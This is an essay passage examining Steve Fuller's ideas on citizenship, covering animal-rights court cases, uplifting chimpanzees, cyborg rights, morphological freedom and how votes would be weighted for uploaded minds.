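The theory that a right-holder must be able to choose also doesn't supply the duties Fuller wants, because it doesn't require the right-holder to give anything in return. An absolute monarch, for example, could have claims on everyone without owing anyone duties. The demand for reciprocity comes from Fuller's republican idea of citizenship. His charge therefore succeeds against anyone who says that chimpanzees are already citizens in his sense, but not against someone who says only that chimpanzees have rights.

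### How courts have treated the duties argument

A New York appeals court accepted the duties argument in one of Wise's cases, about Tommy, a chimpanzee who lived alone in a cage in a warehouse. Wise's organisation, the Nonhuman Rights Project, sought a writ of habeas corpus, which has a court examine whether a detention is lawful. Presiding Justice Peters (2014), in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, wrote for a unanimous court that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or answer for their actions, so it was inappropriate to give them a right to liberty. In a footnote, the court explained that people who cannot bear duties still keep their rights because human beings "collectively" have the ability.

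That footnote makes *Lavery* less helpful to Fuller than it first appears, because it protects individuals on the basis of their species, a criterion he rejects. The court also relied on a dictionary that defined a person as a being capable of "rights and duties". The dictionary had misquoted the jurist John Salmond, who wrote "rights or duties", which would include a being capable of rights alone. Soderberg, in the *Vermont Journal of Environmental Law*, thinks this error contributed to the result.

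New York's highest court gave duties a smaller role in 2022, when it ruled on Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. Writing for the majority in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of humans "because they are humans". She treated elephants' inability to take on duties as a supporting point. Rowan Wilson, one of two dissenting judges, replied that anyone who ties rights to duties confuses those who can confer rights with those who can hold them. American law already protects eagles from capture and dogs from torture, though neither has legal duties. Wilson also pointed out that judges had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property, a comparison the majority called "odious".

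The Colorado Supreme Court decided *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025) by reading the word "person" in the state's habeas statute as excluding animals. The justices mentioned duties only when summarising a Connecticut case. They also denied that the writ depends on passing "some type of autonomous capacity test", a phrase that comes close to describing what Fuller proposes for citizenship.

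Later cases have had the same result. In July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal for a group of zoo chimpanzees, as Pluta (2026) reported in *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo*. One justice, Elizabeth Welch, would have heard it, according to Coleman (2026) in *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees*. In October a Pennsylvania appeals court rejected a petition for five elephants. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, Judge Kunselman (2026) called them "chattels" and adopted the trial judge's view that "person" does not extend to them, though the decision sets no precedent. Hawaii's Supreme Court had yet to decide the question when it heard the case of Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, on 9 November. Their lawyer told the justices that the zoo was a world away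 from the elephants' native forests, as Angarone (2026) reported in *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*.

The move from duties to species matters for uplift because a chimpanzee that could keep promises and answer for its conduct would have a good reply to the reasoning in *Lavery*, but none to a court that reserves the writ for humans. Legislators would have to change the law for it. Another part of the New York and Colorado rulings gives Fuller some support. Both courts objected that the elephants' lawyers wanted to move the animals from one confinement to another rather than free them, which resembles his complaint about sanctuaries.

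### Singer and *Zoopolis*

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer argues that a being has interests if it can suffer, and that similar interests deserve equal consideration whoever has them. Equal consideration does not mean identical treatment, since a pig has an interest in avoiding pain but none in voting. Singer is a utilitarian and treats talk of rights as convenient political shorthand, so his case against factory farming would stand even if Fuller persuaded him to stop using the word.

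These reasons also apply to far more animals than uplift could reach. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and a programme for a few clever species would help almost none of them. Fuller responds by questioning how much suffering should matter. He notes that in Abrahamic theology suffering is an opportunity for deep learning, something to overcome and not always to avoid. That may be true of some human suffering, but not of a hen's in a battery cage.

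Like Singer, Fuller is not persuaded by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who defended favouring humans out of simple group loyalty.

*Zoopolis* (2011), by Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, is more awkward for Fuller because it offers animals citizenship without uplift. Donaldson and Kymlicka divide animals by their relationship to human society and argue that wild animals should have sovereignty over their territories. Animals that live among people without being domesticated, such as pigeons and urban foxes, should have a status like that of resident foreigners. Domesticated animals should be full citizens, because people brought them into human society and bred them to depend on it.

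For Donaldson and Kymlicka, citizenship includes duties. Dogs learn not to bite or jump on strangers, and sheep can contribute by grazing if the work suits them. Domesticated animals also show what they want, and people who know them well can interpret this and speak for them in politics. Donaldson and Kymlicka borrow this model of "dependent agency" from work on citizenship for people with cognitive disabilities.

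The charge of segregation doesn't apply to this proposal, at least for domesticated animals. Fuller could still say that a well-trained dog obeys rules without helping to make them, and that its citizenship is what he calls "protected dependency". He would be right by his own definition of a citizen. But the dog does have obligations suited to its abilities, so he can no longer say that everyone who declines to uplift animals wants them to have rights without duties. It is harder to say whether a dog can owe a duty or has only learnt a habit, and *Zoopolis* needs a fairly modest notion of duty to show that it can owe one.

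### Consent and the likeness to colonialism

A chimpanzee cannot consent to uplift, because it would need the abilities that uplift provides to understand what it was agreeing to. Fuller looks for a partial solution in the work of the philosopher Andrew Fenton, who suggests adapting the ethics of research on children to chimpanzees. Researchers would get the animals used to the equipment and teach them a clear way to refuse. A chimpanzee could then refuse an injection, but it still could not refuse to become a different kind of creature.

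The futurist George Dvorsky defends uplift on the grounds that uplifted animals, if they kept their memories, would recognise that their lives had improved. Parents similarly hope for later approval when they send an unwilling child to school. But uplift would also change the standards by which the animal judged its earlier life, so its approval would be weak evidence that the change had been good for the animal it used to be. An animal altered as an embryo would have no earlier life to compare with its new one.

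Fuller admits that Dvorsky's position is "not so far from the classic defence of imperialism", according to which a stronger people has an obligation to prepare others for life as equals. He even takes Europe's efforts to open trade with the rest of the world as a template, though he calls their legacy "very chequered". In *How Far Could Animal Rights Go Anyway?*, Riggio (2016) agrees with his friend Fuller that animal rights thinking segregates animals, but rejects uplift as "cross-species imperialism". He objects that uplift assumes there is only one way to be intelligent and ranks every other kind of mind below it.

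The comparison with colonialism is imperfect, because colonised peoples were already the equals of those who claimed to be civilising them, whereas chimpanzees lack the abilities that Fuller's republic requires. It is more accurate about how power can be abused. Compulsory schooling is Fuller's favourite precedent for uplift, and Canada's use of it to separate Indigenous children from their languages and families is one of the clearest examples of that abuse. Brin's novels contain a similar warning, since most of their alien species hold those they uplift in servitude for about 100,000 years. A welfare state that paid for uplift would at least need to forbid the owners of uplifted animals from profiting from it, but Fuller proposes no such rule.

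### Reviving the Neanderthals

At a Yale conference in December 2013, Fuller asked Dvorsky about bringing back the Neanderthals, which the geneticist George Church had suggested might be possible using recovered DNA and a surrogate mother. Fuller reasoned that nearly everyone in the debate would accept Neanderthals as persons, and that if persons are good in themselves, reviving them would add value to the world. By Fuller's account, Dvorsky replied that they would probably be miserable and that their time had passed. Fuller thought this "profoundly conservative" because it implied that each species has a natural place, and he expected a supporter of uplift to have given up that idea.

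Dvorsky's answer does not depend on reverence for nature. The first revived Neanderthal would grow up as an experiment, with no community of its own kind, and anyone could object to that. But the first uplifted chimpanzee would be just as alone, so the same objection applies to uplift, which Dvorsky supports. Fuller's argument is weak for a different reason. People can value existing persons without thinking they ought to create more of them. Otherwise, they would have the same reason to have as many children as possible.

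### God's image and the other animals

Fuller's confidence in uplift rests partly on his belief that human beings are made in God's image and can continue the work of creation. He argued in court in 2005 for teaching intelligent design. In *Social Epistemology Transformed*, the science-studies scholar William Lynch (2016) objects that Fuller's belief in a human "spark of the divine" sets people above animals. Lynch also criticises Fuller's use of theodicy, the attempt to reconcile a good God with the existence of evil, because it can excuse any amount of suffering as a step towards a better future. On Lynch's reading, Fuller would not count the suffering of other species as a legitimate objection to his project.

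If God gave the divine image only to *Homo sapiens*, the theology would contradict Fuller's claim that human status is open to others. But Fuller can treat the image as a set of abilities, such as understanding and remaking nature. An uplifted dolphin with those abilities would then share in it, which would fit his view of humanity as something beings achieve. This version is consistent, though it leaves little of the traditional doctrine, in which people have the image before they achieve anything.

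Fuller's theology is more harmful to animals that have not yet qualified for citizenship. In an interview with Luke Robert Mason (*Dawn of the Transhuman Era*, 2020), he explained human exceptionalism as the idea that animals repeat a cycle of reproduction while people break out of it, so it is "kind of okay for animals to die". He also bases the case for uplift on the claim that only humans understand nature well enough to direct its course. Uplift research would probably harm many animals before it produced a single citizen, and someone who expects later knowledge to justify earlier sacrifices has little reason to stop the research.

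Lynch overlooks Fuller's proposal in the *Prolegomena* to relax the limits on risky research with human volunteers, so that scientists need not endanger animals in experiments that reveal little about people. But Fuller's main reason is the benefit to humans, and volunteers could not replace chimpanzees in research on how to uplift chimpanzees.

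## Cyborgs, uploaded minds and equality between unlike bodies

Machines and animals would have to join Fuller's republic, but cyborgs, people who have built technology into their bodies, already belong to it because others recognise them as human. The difficulty with cyborgs is how far members can change themselves and still live together as equals.

Transhumanists claim a right to make such changes, which they call morphological freedom. Fuller (2016), in *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism*, defines it as the right to be as one wishes, so long as this does not interfere with anyone else's right to do the same. It appears in the Transhumanist Bill of Rights, which Zoltan Istvan took to the Capitol in December 2015 while running for US president. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that, on a similar condition, people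 should be free to do whatever they want, and transhumanists extend this freedom to being whoever they want.

In his 2020 interview with Mason, Fuller called this the latest development in liberalism, which began when people's identities were no longer tied to their birth. From the late eighteenth century, the law increasingly let people settle their status by private contract, so a man could sell his labour in the city instead of inheriting his father's job. Fuller regards that as already "a kind of morphological freedom". He cites Martine Rothblatt as someone who has taken it much further. Rothblatt, who promotes BINA48, is transgender and writes about the legal position of people with several identities, some of them online.

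The history is sound, but a labourer who moved to the city kept a body much like everyone else's, with the same need for food and sleep. A new kind of body could change what a person needs from others and what he can do to them, so an argument for letting people choose their work does not automatically extend to letting them choose their bodies. Fuller himself asks what would hold a society together if people could move at will between the categories that organise it, such as gender and age.

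### The dispute over "cishuman"

Fuller modelled "cishuman" on "cisgender", the word for people whose gender matches the one they were assigned at birth. Trans activists use "cisgender" partly to challenge the assumption that birth determines a person's gender. Fuller likewise uses "cishuman" to challenge the assumption that only those born *Homo sapiens* can be human.

In 2023 he applied the word to a fellow transhumanist, Stefan Sorgner, a philosopher at John Cabot University in Rome. In *How to Be a Bioconservative Transhumanist*, Fuller complains that the cyborgs in Sorgner's book *We Have Always Been Cyborgs* must begin life as *Homo sapiens*. However much they enhance themselves, they either remain in the species or evolve into a biological successor. Sorgner quickly sets aside uploading, the copying of a mind into a computer so that it can continue there. Fuller thinks this ties philosophy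 to the current scientific consensus, although scientists have repeatedly changed their minds about what is possible.

In *Smear Gel Paper for a Contingent Marble Sculpture*, Sorgner replies that he never ruled out silicon-based persons. He considers them unlikely in the near future, and asks what he could base his reflections on if not current science. He also rejects the label "cishuman", which by analogy with "cisgender" should mean someone who identifies with the species assigned at birth. Sorgner has never claimed that everyone born to human parents must stay in the species, and he leaves open whether their enhanced descendants would still belong to it.

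Sorgner's argument is stronger here, because predicting that silicon persons are a long way off does not make birth in the species a condition of being human. Fuller's complaint is fairer as a point about priorities, since Sorgner's policies are mostly biomedical and would be of little use if silicon persons arrived sooner.

The comparison with gender also raises a problem for Fuller that Sorgner does not mention. Many trans activists want the law to accept a person's own declaration of gender. In Fuller's republic, existing members decide whom to admit, so a newcomer's declaration would count for little, and a machine that had identified as human for years could still fail Turing Test 2.0.

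In *Entering the Intellectual Discourses on "On Transhumanism"*, Sorgner classes Fuller's approach as anthropocentric because it treats rationality as morally relevant. Sorgner thinks reason is a product of evolution that helps people communicate and has no moral authority of its own, whereas philosophers used to regard it as a divine spark that entitled people to respect. He bases respect on the capacity to suffer, and he would extend personhood to some animals and perhaps to AIs with bodies.

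Fuller's view is "anthropocentric" in the sense that he takes his standard from qualities people prize in themselves, as he would happily admit, but it does not favour *Homo sapiens*, since a rational machine could meet the standard. Sorgner's alternative is more favourable to animals but less egalitarian. He holds that beings with a greater capacity for suffering deserve more respect, proposes several levels of personhood, and accepts that some human beings may not be persons. Fuller, by contrast, gives all citizens the same standing once they are admitted.

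### Neil Harbisson's wish to leave

Fuller also accuses Sorgner of ignoring the artist Neil Harbisson, who was born unable to see colour. An antenna implanted in his skull turns light into sound, so he hears colours, including infrared and ultraviolet, which other people cannot perceive. At the South by Southwest festival in 2016, Harbisson and the researcher Rich MacKinnon proposed five cyborg civil rights, which The Next Web (2018) lists as freedom from disassembly, freedom of morphology, equality for mutants, bodily sovereignty and "organic naturalization".

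Harbisson could presumably pass any test of humanity that Fuller devised, but he does not want to be called human. He told Costa that the definition of the human species leaves out his antenna and extra senses, so it "does not entirely describe me" (*In the future we will be able to decide to be cyborgs*). He calls himself transpecies. According to Guinness World Records' *World's first cyborg is fighting for transpecies rights and welcomes AI takeover* (2023), he founded the Transpecies Society after many people told him they did not feel completely human either. Some of them identified with another animal, and others with species that do not exist.

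Harbisson's reason for leaving depends on equating "human" with *Homo sapiens*, which Fuller rejects. If "human" names a status, an antenna could take Harbisson out of the species without affecting his humanity. Fuller could tell him that he is still a citizen. That would answer Harbisson's argument, but he would still want to leave, and a republic ought to have some way for members to resign.

The rules for renouncing citizenship offer a partial model. Many states allow it only for people who have another nationality, because a stateless person has no government to protect them. Harbisson would likewise need another status to move into. That status would have to include duties, because otherwise anyone facing a prison sentence could avoid it by declaring that he was no longer human.

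The Polish philosopher Aleksandra Łukaszewicz tries to supply that status. In *Are Cyborgs Persons* (2021), she draws on the American philosopher Joseph Margolis, who held that human persons are products of language and culture as well as biology. On his account, an infant becomes a person by learning to take part in a shared way of life. She argues that, on this view, a cyborg can be a person too, despite its unusual body. She classes Harbisson as a "strong" cyborg because his implant merges with his senses and changes how he perceives. She classes the engineer Kevin Warwick, who put chips in his body temporarily for experiments, as a "weak" one.

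Łukaszewicz borrows Turing Test 2.0 from Fuller but would use it to admit candidates to personhood instead of humanity. She and the psychologist Paweł Fortuna describe a survey of 322 Poles in *Crossing the Border of Humanity* (Michałowska 2022), the proceedings of a conference on cyborgs. Participants judged a human, a cyborg, a female-looking robot, a social robot, an animal and an algorithm on 12 attributes, such as kindness and self-control. They also said which characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death and which would be harder to hurt. Their answers varied by degree instead of dividing the characters into those with moral status and those without. In the same volume, Fuller reports that the cyborg, whom Harbisson represented, scored slightly below the human. He says one can perhaps see why Harbisson might want separate rights.

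The result could equally count against separate rights. If the public already regards cyborgs as slightly less than persons, a special legal category could make that prejudice official. Łukaszewicz and Fortuna also infer that moral status can be gained and lost, but their survey measured how people attribute status, and people can be wrong about it. They acknowledge that their test could leave some humans unrecognized.

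Fuller leaves the choice between humanity and personhood open, though he notes in Michałowska's volume that the law still defines every other kind of person by comparison with the individual human. He adds that if the test is for personhood, non-human persons who have passed should eventually be able to administer a version of it themselves. Machines that passed should be able to do the same in his own republic, since they would be members. Whether there should be one status or several remains in dispute. Fuller condemned "separate but equal" treatment for chimpanzees, who, unlike Harbisson, had not asked for it. Yet several of Harbisson's five rights would fit within existing human rights, which already protect bodily integrity, so he could have most of what he wants without a separate status.

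### Locke's assumption about bodies

Even if every cyborg stayed, the members might have too little in common to treat one another as equals. In the 2016 essay, Fuller traces this problem to John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher whose social contract theory shaped liberal politics. On Fuller's reading, Locke thought that people had different abilities but a similar overall balance of strengths and weaknesses. A strong farmer who cannot read a contract needs a frail lawyer, and the lawyer needs the farmer's food. Both are mortal and neither can manage alone, so both have reason to accept common rules. Someone who never ages, or who lives on a server, may need the others much less.

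Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* partly conflicts with this reading. Locke says that virtue or ability can raise some people above others, and that by equality he means each person's right not to be subject to another's authority. People can hold this right even when they differ greatly in power. But the powerful may have less reason to respect it when they no longer depend on anyone, so Fuller's worry about motives remains serious. Locke also appeals to people being "creatures of the same species and rank", which does not help justify equality in a republic that admits other species.

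Fuller finds a possible replacement in the welfare state, whose members share risks because the healthy may fall ill and the rich may become poor. He compares this to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society. If anyone might one day become an upload, everyone has a reason to want fair rules for uploads. This is promising, but insurance works best when people cannot choose their risks. People who could choose their own form, and afford a good one, would have a good idea of which rules would not affect them.

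### Responsibility, energy and merged minds

Locke also made individuals answerable for their own actions. Before then, Fuller says, a noble accused of murder might negotiate a settlement, while the authorities might lock up serfs in general until one confessed. Holding individuals responsible requires a way to tell that the person in court is the same person who committed the crime. Fuller thinks transhumanists neglect this, because morphological freedom is more about "who you want to be (now)" than about remaining yourself over time. He suggests they would welcome something like bankruptcy, which would let people try out a form and walk away if it went badly.

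Bankruptcy is a sensible model for failed experiments but a poor one for crimes. An embezzler who uploaded himself and deleted his memory of the theft would still have the money. The law could hold him liable, just as a company still owes its debts after changing its name. The case would be harder if he had duplicated himself before his arrest. Both versions would remember the theft, and a court could make them repay the money jointly, but it would have to decide whether to imprison one or both.

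People with different kinds of bodies would also compete for energy. Fuller points out that a million living people need far less of it than a million computers each simulating one person, because brains are much more efficient. He expects the gap to close if one computer runs many minds, since human brains are so alike that each additional mind would need less energy than the one before. He guesses that a thousand simulated people might then use about as much energy as one living person. That number is purely illustrative, as nobody has yet simulated a human brain.

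An equal ration of energy would therefore give some citizens more life than others. Giving all citizens whatever their form requires would let anyone burden the rest by choosing a form that needs more resources. It seems fair to ask people to pay for a luxury, but a dying woman who uploads herself to survive has not chosen a luxury in the ordinary sense. Fuller offers no rule for these cases. He says in Michałowska's volume that the field still lacks the mathematics to settle what counts as equivalent when beings with different bodies claim the same resources. Deciding what each of them deserves is a political question, even if mathematics could measure what each uses.

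Fuller also imagines many minds on one machine interacting until they acquire versions of one another's memories and perhaps merge into a single intelligence, like the Borg in *Star Trek*. Some people might choose to merge, and a republic would then have to decide whether a merged mind of a thousand people had one vote or a thousand, and whether all of them were guilty if it broke the law.

### A hundred streams to one download

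Fuller bases his suggestion about representation on the British music charts, which at the time counted 100 streams of a song as equal to one download. He compares embodied people to downloads and uploaded people to streams. A computer could project uploaded people as holograms wherever they were wanted. They would have the greatest freedom of form, but in return would have to band together to be heard. At that ratio, one million uploaded people would have the same political weight as 10,000 embodied ones.

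Fuller does not discuss people who copy themselves to gain votes. A fixed ratio would make this harder but would not prevent it. If every mind had a full vote, a single upload in a town of 10,000 embodied voters could make 10,000 copies of itself and win any election by one vote. With the discount, it would need slightly more than a million minds. That is an obstacle only while copies require a lot of energy, and on Fuller's own reasoning they would come to require less, since no two minds are more alike than a person and a fresh duplicate.

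The discount also penalises people who have done nothing wrong, such as the dying woman who uploaded herself and never made a copy. She would lose 99% of her vote. A better rule would make copies share the vote of the person they came from, which would defeat the scheme however many copies were made. Copies that had lived apart for years and developed different views could apply for votes of their own. Parents also create new voters, but their children take about 18 years to reach voting age and often disagree with them. The rule would also help with Bryson's worry about manufactured majorities, but only for minds that began as copies of a citizen.

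The comparison with music charts is weakest on equality. A stream counts for less than a purchase because it is a smaller act. Someone who buys a song may play it hundreds of times. But an uploaded person is not a hundredth of a person, at least if she has passed the same test as everybody else. Democracies tolerate some unequal weighting. In the European Parliament, a Maltese voter has roughly ten times the weight of a German one, so that small countries are still represented. But that weighting doesn't depend on what voters are made of, and a republic that ignores material origin when it admits citizens can hardly use it to weight their votes. The analogy therefore fails as a rule for Fuller's republic, though he says only that he is "tempted" by it and that it covers a very simple and extreme case.

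### Unequal access to enhancement

Some people will be able to afford better bodies than others long before anyone uploads a mind. When asked in 2020 for the most serious ethical dilemma facing transhumanism, Fuller named two, the first being inequality. He told Mason that transhumanism could "exacerbate the worst tendencies of capitalism" and would need some kind of welfare state to avoid widening existing differences. He credited Istvan with bringing transhumanist issues into ordinary politics, but thought the movement's programme focused too much on the individual. He complained that when transhumanists do think collectively, they mostly talk about existential risk.

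Public funding would help with enhancements that resemble vaccines, which are cheap and benefit even those who go without. It would help less with enhancements whose benefit is an advantage over other people. If a memory implant gets its owner a job, the state would have to keep buying newer implants for everyone else, and people who preferred their original brains would face pressure to accept one. Fuller expects a transhumanist society to tolerate the unenhanced, which is less than treating them as equals. Morphological freedom includes the condition that nobody's choice may interfere with anyone else's, but this does not settle whether outcompeting a neighbour counts as interference.

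Inequality is especially dangerous in Fuller's republic because its members set the standard for membership. He praised Wollstonecraft for arguing that including women would raise the standard for everybody. If enhanced citizens raised it again, the children of people who could not afford enhancement might no longer qualify. A welfare state could pay for these children to catch up, but only if the enhanced majority kept voting for the taxes. Guaranteeing citizenship to everyone born to citizens would protect them more reliably, but it would bring back the right by birth that Fuller wanted to replace.
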